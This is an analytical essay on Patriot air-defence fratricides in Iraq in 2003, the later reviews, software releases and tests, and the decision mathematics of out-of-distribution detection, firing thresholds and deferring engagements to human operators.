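Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The crew can stop a launch, but if they can't tell when they should, the system will fire at whatever the software selects. The crew may not even be watching. Government Executive reports that the crew of the Patriot that targeted an American F-16 had left the system running automatically while they took cover.

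He is no longer sure what adequate training would involve. People are poor at watching a system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably. If he is right, more training alone won't make the veto dependable.

Operators who distrust a working system can be just as dangerous. Hawley gives the example of a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together and a crew that insists on closely supervising each engagement cannot keep up. If eight missiles arrive within a minute and an operator spends 15 seconds checking each one, the operator can check only four in that time, and any others that have to wait for approval will get through.

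The shootdowns encouraged this kind of distrust. If the 15 missile tracks that Echo Battery's officers reportedly ignored the day after the F/A-18 was lost had been real, holding fire could have been disastrous. Fear of blame may also push crews toward holding fire, since Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. Training only on false alarms could have the same effect, so crews also need to practise for real attacks, in which the software is right and hesitating lets a missile through.

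## What the Defense Science Board recommended and what changed

From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its members were mostly retired officers, consultants and people from defence companies. They were asked to draw lessons from the campaign and judge whether the Army could build them into later versions of Patriot and its planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS). Several of the bodies investigating the shootdowns briefed the task force, which was not itself an accident inquiry. Its full report is classified, but the public has a January 2005 summary, with about three pages of findings, and two extracts that Hawley published.

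### One success and three shortfalls

The task force called the missile defence a "substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as intercepts because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable intercept. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claims all nine as intercepts without qualification. The task force had reason to be cautious. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with intercepting 41 of 42 Scuds in 1991, and that a congressional panel later put the number at no more than four out of 47.

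The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds, did not break up in flight. They were still a challenge to intercept because their range was short and they had to be hit high up in case they carried chemical warheads. Automatic operation had therefore done the job the Army wanted it for, and any reform that slowed it down risked letting missiles through.

The first of the three shortfalls was in Mode 4, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had failed in exercises long before the war. The task force wanted it repaired and also wanted further protection, such as safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A corridor helps only if the software or the crew matches it to the track on the screen. The Tornado was already following the published procedure for returning to base when the software labelled it a missile.

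The task force's next finding was that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships shared the air picture poorly. The communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that the three systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and even that connection was sometimes weak.

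Finally, the task force criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The system worked largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews faced a handful of missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights.

### Findings and untested remedies

Some of these criticisms are better supported than others. Mode 4 had performed badly enough in exercises to justify the criticism even without the shootdowns, and it is a fact that the links were missing. The criticism of automation relies more on judgement. The task force wrote only that the operating philosophy "seemed to be a poor match" for the campaign, and it acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in each incident.

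The task force recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. In the extracts Hawley published, it called for "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" that gives operators awareness and control of engagements. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

The public summary describes no trial in which crews with more control shot at fewer friendly aircraft, and it gives no estimate of how many missiles such crews might let through. The missing estimate matters more, because the task force expected harder wars in which Patriot would fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, leaving operators the least time to approve each shot. The classified report may address this conflict between operator control and speed, but the summary does not resolve it.

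The word "awareness" in the extract is important because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already have stopped the engagement. A stronger veto would probably have changed nothing without a better air picture. On this reading, the proposal for more human control depends on repairing the IFF and the data links first.

Hawley's team had briefed the Army a month before the task force's report appeared, and had also asked for soldiers to be the real decision makers and for crews with more expertise. Hawley presents the task force's conclusions as reinforcement, and they do add some support. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups had drawn on the Army's investigations of the same two shootdowns.

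Outside critics thought the published findings did not properly address the technical faults. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified material was "pretty vague". Theodore Postol suspected that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. He also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had made large course corrections to reach the jets. If he was right about the radar, an operator with more control would still have been looking at a false track. A homing fault would mean that an interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft nobody had aimed at, and the operator could reduce that risk before launch only by firing less often.

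### Removing the authority to fire

The Air Force had already imposed a much blunter form of human control by withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the F/A-18's loss. Hawley writes that a battery could then engage only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

The order addressed the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew had fired under self-defence rules. Its main drawback was delay. Suppose a ballistic missile is 40 seconds from its target and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the missile. The crew then has 25 seconds to launch. If it takes 30 seconds to get an answer from the chain of command, approval arrives five seconds too late. Hawley says the order in essence took Patriot "out of the fight".

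No Patriot launched again during the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles entered its area of responsibility. The campaign therefore never tested whether the order would cause batteries to miss an incoming missile. Switching every battery off would have produced the same record of no friendly losses and no missed missiles.

Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in January 2017. By then the U.S. Army had made remote approval somewhat more practical. One of the first repairs it announced in December 2004 was a satellite radio link between the battalion control centre and the headquarters responsible for identification and engagement. The link carried voice and data, so the battalion could ask questions and see more of the air picture. But the battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only through a neighbour's radio, and a battery in that position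 would still have struggled to get an answer in time.

### PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center

The larger repair was a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), that the Army wrote to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The Army tested it with soldiers from mid-2006 to early 2007 and used the same test to try a different way of deciding whether to fire.

The new arrangement added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team works from a wider range of information. If the idea succeeded, this center would give the order to fire instead of the battery's cabin and the battalion control center. The Army implicitly accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

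Hawley set two conditions for success. The centre had to know enough beyond what a battery knew to make better decisions, and it had to make them fast enough. The first condition is hard to meet because a bigger team looking at the same tracks could make the same mistake as the batteries, as the battalion control centre did on the night the F/A-18 was lost.

The test could not settle either point. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the services, gives one reason in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* (2007). The Army had only one simulator that could feed realistic targets into a Patriot, so it could test only one battery at a time. It therefore could not test how a centre would coordinate several batteries, and the F/A-18 incident had arisen from reports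 passing among batteries. DOT&E was also still asking the Army to model IFF in its simulators, and an IFF failure had contributed to the Tornado's loss.

Patriot exchanged information with other air and missile defence systems much better than it had in a 2002 demonstration. It met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not against others, and its results against aircraft and cruise missiles were mixed.

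### Why fratricides recurred in the test

The crews in the test still shot at friendly aircraft. Hawley, who evaluated human performance in the test, reports that fratricides and the conditions that produce them were "all-too-frequent". He gives no count, so the new software cannot be compared with the old.

Part of the explanation is that the information reaching the crews was still unreliable. The system dropped tracks, matched them wrongly and lost network connections.

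The crews were also unready. The test unit spent months completing its scheduled training events but did not reach the performance they were meant to produce. Hawley cites low standards, unsuitable methods, poor feedback and too little attention to fighting an air battle. DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and, for some tasks, required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Because Hawley had long argued for better training, DOT&E's finding is useful support, although DOT&E's public account does not mention the fratricides.

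The recurrence is more worrying because test planners rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses. The Fire Coordination Center also did not get a fair test. When an undertrained crew makes a mistake with a new system, evaluators cannot tell how much is due to the training and how much to the system.

Hawley's account of what happened to the results explains why such problems persist. When a test reveals an equipment fault, Army rules require the programme's manager to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. For a training fault, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which need not reply. Hawley describes "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6 on the promise of later repairs. Those requesting the release then mostly ignored the human problems.

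He found the same pattern in two decades of earlier assessments. Problems with operators had begun to appear in tests before the war, but officials had treated them as isolated training matters that someone could fix later, and mostly nobody did. This seems to me a more convincing explanation than simple ignorance, because it accounts for how officials could hear a warning several times without it having any effect.

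### Later tests

DOT&E's reports make it possible to follow the software through two more major releases.

| Release | Test period | Improvement or success | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Better exchange of information with other systems | Some tasks demanded more expertise than Army training provided |
| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Better performance against some threats | Worse performance against others, and no robust test with other systems |
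| PDB-8 | 2016–17 | Intercepts of all five flight-test targets | Training still inadequate for complex engagements |

Training was inadequate in all of these tests, and in the test of an intermediate release, PDB-6.5. DOT&E reports that before the PDB-7 test, the Army moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. That may have been sensible for those units, but it also fits Hawley's complaint that soldiers routinely leave hands-on air battle jobs before they become good at them. He credits the Army with adding oversight to firing decisions and with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, which he considers perhaps its most important change. But in 2017 he found that courses had not become substantially longer.

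Several gaps in testing bear directly on the two shootdowns. DOT&E's *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* (2005) asked the Army to test Patriot during large joint exercises, among many types of aircraft and other weapons. In its report for 2017, DOT&E was still asking for this, and still waiting for a flight test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, which the Army had once scheduled for December 2007. The flight test would help engineers check their models of the class of missile that the software mistook the Tornado for, though it would not show that Patriot spares friendly jets.

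The task force's "unbriefed surprises" had not been fully adopted either. DOT&E was still recommending flight tests in which crews would not know when a target was coming. A crew that knows the launch time can intercept a target competently without showing how it would respond to an unfamiliar symbol that appears on its display without warning.

PDB-8 addressed the 2003 failures more directly. The Army designed it to reduce false tracks, improve identification and make better use of Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. If IFF is more dependable, an aircraft that doesn't reply is more likely to be an enemy, but a power failure like the one the Tornado probably had would also disable Mode 5.

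### A shared air picture

The task force had expected MEADS to solve much of the isolation problem, with Patriot migrating to it fully around 2015. But the Defense Department decided not to field MEADS and ended American involvement in its development in 2013.

The Army replaced that part of the plan with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* describes a network that joins Patriot radars and launchers to Sentinel surveillance radars and to the centres where soldiers direct engagements. A crew no longer has to depend on its own radar. If a Patriot radar shows a missile and another radar tracks a slow aircraft in the same place, soldiers can see the contradiction before they fire.

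The network can also spread a mistake, as the units' reports to one another did on 2 April 2003. IBCS reduces that risk only if it preserves conflicting sensor data instead of merging it into one high-confidence label. Patriot's new radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), may have faults of its own, and the Army planned more operational tests of it in fiscal 2026.

Army Times' *Latest variant of Patriot missile misfired in major test of command system* reports that IBCS failed its first limited test with users in 2016, after the Army had spent days trying to get it running. It went through a second such test in 2020 and has since entered full-rate production. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, reports plans to send it to Europe, the Indo-Pacific and Guam.

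How well the Integrated Battle Command System prevents fratricide is not public. DOT&E completed a classified report on the main operational test in March 2023 and later reported publicly that the Army still had deficiencies to correct. A follow-on test ended with a missile firing on 2 October 2025, which the Army describes as successful in DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. A successful intercept is evidence that the network can guide a shot, but not that it can recognise a friendly target.

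### The record since 2003

No government appears to have officially confirmed a Patriot fratricide since 2003, but it would take many sorties to show that the reforms are the reason. At the 2003 rate of about one loss in 20,500 sorties, there would have to be about 61,000 comparable sorties without a loss to make chance an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Comparable sorties are those flown near batteries with similar freedom to fire, and the Air Force's restrictions removed much of that freedom.

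The most serious possible exception is the crash of a Ukrainian F-16 during a Russian missile and drone attack on 26 August 2024, which killed its pilot, Oleksii Mes. A member of Ukraine's parliament blamed a Patriot and poor coordination between units. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot* noted that nobody had yet produced evidence for this. According to the Kyiv Independent, The Telegraph reported within days that the early investigation pointed to a Patriot, while two unnamed senior American officers told The New York Times that this was unlikely.

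President Zelenskyy dismissed the air force's commander four days after the crash, according to Michigan Public's *Ukrainian president Zelenskyy fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash* (2024). The timing is suggestive but does not establish what hit the aircraft. Ukrinform's *In F-16 crash inquiry, Ukraine plays key role* reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the details and left the matter to Ukrainian investigators.

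The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Patriot might have been responsible. According to EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet*, the Journal's sources linked the loss to the fact that Ukraine's Patriots lacked Link 16, a secure network for sharing the air picture. In July 2025 the Ukrainian outlet 112.ua treated the shootdown as known, but added that the state had not officially disclosed it. It also mentioned another possible explanation, that debris from a Russian missile had hit the jet.

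There is therefore still no official cause. If a Patriot was responsible and the missing network contributed, the loss would closely match the task force's description of a battery operating alone. It would be weaker evidence about the American reforms, because Ukrainian crews were operating the system with different links and procedures.

Two other recent incidents were reportedly caused by aircraft, not Patriot batteries. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That first statement did not identify the weapon, but Air Data News cites later reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was suspected. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect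 targeting". Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that another US aircraft was responsible.

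## Detecting an unfamiliar input and choosing who decides

A shared air picture can show that two sensors disagree about a track, but the battery still has to fire, hold fire or ask someone. Software could help by flagging tracks unlike those its designers planned for and applying a preset rule for what to do with them. Researchers call this flagging "out-of-distribution detection" and have studied it mostly on photographs. The rule comes from a short calculation that weighs the harm each choice could cause.

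A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags those above a threshold. In most tests, researchers set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, is 5 per cent. They then measure the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector fails to flag. Research papers call this miss rate "FPR@95", which is easy to mistake for the false-alarm rate.

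### Confidence and distance

The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's own confidence. A system might refuse to label anything below 80 per cent. This method fails mainly because low confidence means that no known label scores far above the rest, and an input unlike every known class can still score high on one label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, confidence and similar scores missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on average. These scores also tended to flag familiar photographs containing several objects, where confidence was low only because more than one label was correct. A confidence threshold also cannot catch the extreme inputs in the theorem that Hein and colleagues proved, because confidence in those approaches 100 per cent.

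A better version uses the overall size of the class scores, which softmax throws away:

total score = log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

In the earlier example, the missile image and the frame of static both received 94 per cent confidence, but their total scores are 4.1 and −4.9, so a threshold at zero would separate them. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compares confidence with the total score on nine sets of unfamiliar images. Switching to the total score cut the average share of unfamiliar images missed from 67 to 48 per cent.

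Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Just before its final layer, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance, a common score, finds the nearest class average and measures the gap in units of that data's normal spread. With a single feature it is simple:

distance = |feature − class average| ÷ standard deviation

If the missiles in the training data flew at an average of 700 metres a second with a standard deviation of 50, a distance score would put a jet flying at 260 metres a second 8.8 standard deviations away. But a network learns features that separate its training classes, and these may leave out the property that makes a new object different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score rated a random dog as less familiar than a random known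 image only 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50, because the network had never been trained to separate dogs from cats.

A distance score can also show that an input is unfamiliar without showing how likely the network is to misclassify it. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. In the four networks they examined closely, a distance threshold set to flag about 1 per cent of familiar images flagged 48 to 92 per cent of the same kind of simulated images without the noise, though the networks still classified these well. It flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of real radar images, which the networks classified less accurately. A battery using this detector would have deferred many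 easy cases while letting through many of the harder ones.

### Disagreement and physical checks

Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and flag inputs on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and one bit when it is split evenly between two classes:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

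Suppose one network assigns a 90 per cent probability to "missile" and another assigns 90 per cent to "aircraft". Their average is an even split, and the disagreement is 0.53 bits. The method mainly fails when the networks make the same mistake. If both assign 90 per cent to "missile", the disagreement is zero, even if both are wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement involves no comparison with the training data, so it works only if the networks happen to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

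Separately trained networks often agree on unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis trained five networks and found that disagreement missed 79 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, while the entropy of a single network missed 62 per cent. Averaging the five total scores missed only 43 per cent. The extra networks therefore helped by cancelling out one another's detection errors rather than by disagreeing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that changing the random seed added little independence among language models that judge other models' answers. A second judge trained from a different seed was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

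Physical consistency checks rely on the laws of motion instead of a network's features. They score an input by the gap between the sensor's measurement and the system's prediction. A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres a second should travel 7.5 kilometres in five seconds, while a jet flying at 250 metres a second should travel 1.25 kilometres. If a track labelled as a ballistic missile has moved only 1.25 kilometres in that time, either the label or the track is wrong. The check would have been less useful for the Tornado, because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a jet's motion.

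The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses two thresholds for such gaps. A moderate gap puts the car into a degraded mode, and a large gap in both satellite positioning and lidar (a laser range sensor) triggers an emergency stop. Stopping is usually safe for a car on a racetrack, but a battery that stops working leaves the place it defends exposed, so it needs a rule that accounts for the danger of doing nothing.

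Consistency checks fail when the sensors go wrong together. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, explains that cross-checking assumes some sensors remain trustworthy, and that an attacker can sometimes distort the combined result by deceiving only the sensor that dominates it. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that methods for combining sensors can mask a fault without identifying which sensor has it. An operator looking at the merged track would then have no reason to suspect a fault. Consistent readings also don't prove that the software has identified an object correctly. A new type of drone obeys the same physics as an old one, so every sensor may measure it correctly while the software mislabels it.

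### What no detector can guarantee

Some of these failures come from the problem itself. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what a detector can achieve if its training data contains only familiar inputs. The paper calls detection "learnable" if, as the training data grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its type of model could achieve, whatever unfamiliar inputs later turn up. It proves that no algorithm can meet this standard if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

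Suppose 10 per cent of familiar tracks look exactly like all the unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar tracks are 1 per cent of the traffic, a detector that accepts every track that looks this way is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one that flags them all is wrong 9.9 per cent of the time. If unfamiliar tracks are half of the traffic, accepting is wrong 50 per cent of the time and flagging only 5 per cent. The better policy depends on how common unfamiliar tracks are, which the detector cannot learn from the training data because that data is the same in both cases.

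Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, detection is not learnable for models of limited complexity even without the overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this result to models of any complexity and a looser standard of learning. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, which may contain unfamiliar inputs or familiar ones that nobody has sampled yet. But Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one.

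These theorems rule out a guarantee that a detector will catch every possible unfamiliar input, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular input. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers need different algorithms for different settings. The favourable case doesn't fit the Tornado's loss well, though, because a descending jet is not far from something familiar.

Recent benchmarks show the same pattern. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test made of 655 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Their subjects belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but people had originally given each photograph one of those labels by mistake, so all of the images resemble something familiar. The table gives one strong network's results on this set and four others, using the best of 21 detectors for each set.

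| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because an operator facing a new kind of object would not know which of the 21 to use. Some failures are also harder to attribute to a close resemblance between new and familiar objects. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), another image benchmark, the detector with the best average result missed 90.6 per cent of wood pellets in a task about almonds.

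The lowest miss rate that Rozumnyi and colleagues achieved on their own set was about 51 per cent. They used a model that matches images to text and gave it a list of plausible lookalikes for each class, written by a language model. When they gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, the miss rate fell to 6 per cent, so the model could tell the objects apart once it had their names. For air defence, this suggests that a list of things that might pass for a missile, such as a descending jet with a dead transponder, could help more than a better score, though not with anything missing from the list.

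False alarms are also a problem. If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 campaign had produced one input, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 2,050 ordinary flights for someone to examine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the set will contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.

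Suppose developers set aside 99 tracks whose true classes they know. They score each track as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true class, so a high score means a poor fit. They use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If that score is 0.8, the system lists every class with a probability of at least 0.2 for a new track. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "missile", 0.40 to "aircraft" and 0.05 to "drone", the system lists "missile" and "aircraft", and it might hand the track to a person because it has listed more than one class.

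The guarantee depends on "exchangeability", which means that the new track comes from the same source as the 99. Its result is then equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations of this assumption are "all too common". When new inputs fit worse than the old ones did, the set omits the true label more often than the guarantee allows.

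*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of classes can also break the guarantee, because the guarantee holds only on average. If the developers' tracks were half missiles and half aircraft, and the sets contained the true label for 98 per cent of missiles and 82 per cent of aircraft, the average would be 90 per cent. In a campaign where nearly every track is a friendly aircraft, the rate would fall to about 82 per cent, even though each aircraft looks the same as before.

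Coverage can drop much further. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using COVID-19 data, set a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage across its tasks ranged from 84 to nearly 100 per cent in validation, and from 12 to 100 per cent after conditions changed. Statistical tests detected a change in every task but could not distinguish harmless changes from catastrophic ones.

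Partial repairs mostly work by making the sets larger. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recovered some of the lost coverage this way when the change stayed within limits. But a set that lists every class the software has gives a crew no useful information, even though it is correct for any object in those classes. If the object belongs to some other class, no set can contain the right answer.

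### The firing threshold

A probability does not decide anything until someone attaches costs to the possible errors. Let p be the probability that a target is a real threat, F the cost of hitting a friend and M the cost of missing a threat. If correct decisions cost nothing and an interceptor always works, the expected costs are:

cost of firing = (1 − p) × F

cost of holding = p × M

Firing is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

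fire when p > F ÷ (F + M)

With F = 10 and M = 30, the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. At these values, it is right to fire whenever the chance of a real threat is above one in four, even if the target is probably friendly. This follows directly from treating a missed threat as three times as bad as killing a friend, so anyone who finds the rule reckless has to reject those values.

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, and it should depend on what the target threatens. M may be very large for a missile with a chemical warhead heading for a crowded camp, but it might be 1 for a missile heading for empty desert, which raises the threshold to 0.91. The threshold also rises, from 0.25 to 0.40, if the interceptor destroys only half of the real threats it is fired at but still reliably hits friendly aircraft, because firing then achieves less.

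### When to ask a person

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer, originally for machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for declining, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it answers at 90 per cent or above and abstains below that. The rule extends easily to errors with unequal penalties. In the firing example, if the penalty for abstaining is 4, abstaining has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.13 and 0.60. If the penalty for abstaining is above 7.5, abstaining is never worthwhile, because firing and holding each have an expected penalty of 7.5 at the threshold, and the better of the two has a lower one everywhere else.

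Chow's rule treats abstention as having a fixed price. In practice, the price depends on who takes over the case and how good they are at it. "Learning to defer" is the name for methods that estimate this and send each case to whichever decision-maker has the lower expected cost:

cost of deferring = expected cost of the person's errors + cost of consulting them

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses a simple penalty of 1 for an expert's mistake plus 0.05 for every consultation, before scaling. For an air-defense battery, the harm from consulting is mainly delay, which can be far worse than 0.05 if a missile gets through in the meantime.

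The person's error rate may also change during a shift. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of these methods assume it doesn't. Their method uses a person's recent record of right and wrong answers to predict how reliable that person will be on the next case, and it adapted better than earlier methods in tests on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech. A Patriot crew would be hard to model this way because it makes very few real engagement decisions and may not learn for months whether one was right.

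Now suppose that the software recommends firing and a person can veto the shot. The check stops half of the false engagements, but it also loses 15 per cent of the true ones, through wrong vetoes or delay. These rates are illustrative, since the experiments on human error did not measure them for trained Patriot crews. The expected cost is:

cost of checking = (1 − p) × 0.5 × F + p × 0.15 × M

The table applies this to two probabilities from the earlier calculation of how often a missile label is right, using F = 10 and M = 30.

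| Probability of a real threat | Fire | Hold | Check with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

When p is 0.71, the check is worse than firing at once, because it prevents 1.45 in losses from attacks on friends but adds 3.2 in losses from threats that get through. When p is 0.20, a check by the same person with the same skill does better than either automatically firing or automatically holding. With these numbers, a check is the best option when p is between about 0.16 and 0.53. The battery should hold below that range and fire above it.

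At 0.71, even if the person became good enough at spotting friends to stop 90 per cent of false engagements, the check would have an expected loss of about 3.5, compared with 2.9 for firing. Losing fewer threats would help more. If the check still stopped half of the false engagements but lost fewer than 7 per cent of the true ones, it would do better than firing. This is a reason to give the person information early, so that the decision takes less time.

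The answer also depends on how bad each error is. If hitting a friend counts as a loss of 30 and missing a threat as a loss of 10, then at a 0.71 probability of a threat the expected loss is 8.7 for firing, 7.1 for holding and 5.4 for checking, so checking becomes the best choice. Two people who agree on all the probabilities can therefore disagree about whether a person should approve each shot, because they weigh deaths from friendly fire and deaths from missed threats differently.

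### When the probability itself is wrong

All of this assumes that p is right, which an unfamiliar input makes doubtful. The 0.71 came from a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 across ordinary friendly flights. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10 for jets descending towards the battery with a dead transponder. If such flights still outnumber missiles 4,000 to 1, the probability that the label is right is about 0.0025. The software would still calculate 0.71, and the screen would look the same, because nobody had measured the error rate for that kind of flight.

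Widening the uncertainty about p, say to anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71, may not change the decision by itself, because the expected costs are linear in p and so depend only on its average. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average is 0.38, and the expected costs are the same as if the crew were sure that p was 0.38. A wider range can change the decision if it shifts the average or if the commander cares about the worst case. Across this range, the worst cost is 9.5 for firing, 21.3 for holding and 5.0 for checking, so a cautious commander would check.

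That result depends on the person still catching half of the false engagements, and this rate may be no more trustworthy than p when the input is strange. If the person has only the software's label, the check might stop no false engagements and still lose 15 per cent of the true ones. It would then be worse than firing, whatever the value of p. Deferring to the person makes sense only if it adds evidence that the software didn't use.

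Requiring a second sensor does this directly. Suppose the sensor confirms 95 per cent of real missiles and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of friendly aircraft, and its errors are independent of the radar's. If p is 0.20 and the battery fires only after confirmation, the expected loss falls to 0.7, compared with 4.9 for the human check. Even when p is 0.71, the expected loss is 1.2, less than half that of firing at once. Every other response has a much higher expected loss, but the calculation assumes that the sensor is available, responds in time and doesn't share the radar's fault. If the data link is down, the battery can't receive confirmation, so the rule prevents it from firing.

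Delay can also bring in new evidence, and at first it has little downside. If the crew has 35 seconds before the last useful launch, waiting 10 seconds still leaves time for an interceptor to arrive, though it reduces the chance of a second shot if the first misses. A short wait might have saved the Tornado. But if the fault persists, such as steady interference, the crew has the same wrong label at the end of the wait and less time to deal with it.

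Holding fire by default is the right response when real threats are rare and the evidence is poor. If the probability of a real threat is 0.05, holding has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 9.5 for firing and 5.0 for the human check. But if that estimate is too low and the true probability is 0.71, holding is much worse, with an expected loss of 21.3. An enemy who learned what makes a battery hold fire could also design missiles to look unfamiliar.

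It is probably best to seek a second sensor first, wait for it as long as the time to last launch allows, and then turn to the person if they have separate information. The system still needs a default of firing or holding in case none of this works, and the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how common real threats are. This procedure can't depend only on an unfamiliarity flag, because detectors miss 50 per cent or more of unfamiliar inputs on the hardest benchmarks, and many strange tracks would arrive with no warning. It would be safer to apply the procedure to every situation of a kind known to be risky, such as a single missile track in airspace full of returning jets.

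### When many cases arrive at once

An operator who can check one track in time may not be able to check twelve. Suppose twelve tracks appear together, each with a 0.40 chance of being a real threat. For each track, the expected loss is 6.0 for firing, 12.0 for holding and 4.8 for checking, so the system refers all twelve to the operator. The operator has time to check only four before it is too late to launch at the other eight.

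| What happens to the eight unchecked tracks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|
| The system holds | 115.2 |
| The system fires | 67.2 |

Firing at all twelve without a human check would give a loss of 72. Deferring to a human is slightly better if the default is to fire and much worse if the default is to hold. The system made the best choice for each track taken separately, but the outcome depended mostly on that default, which an engineer might have treated as a minor setting.

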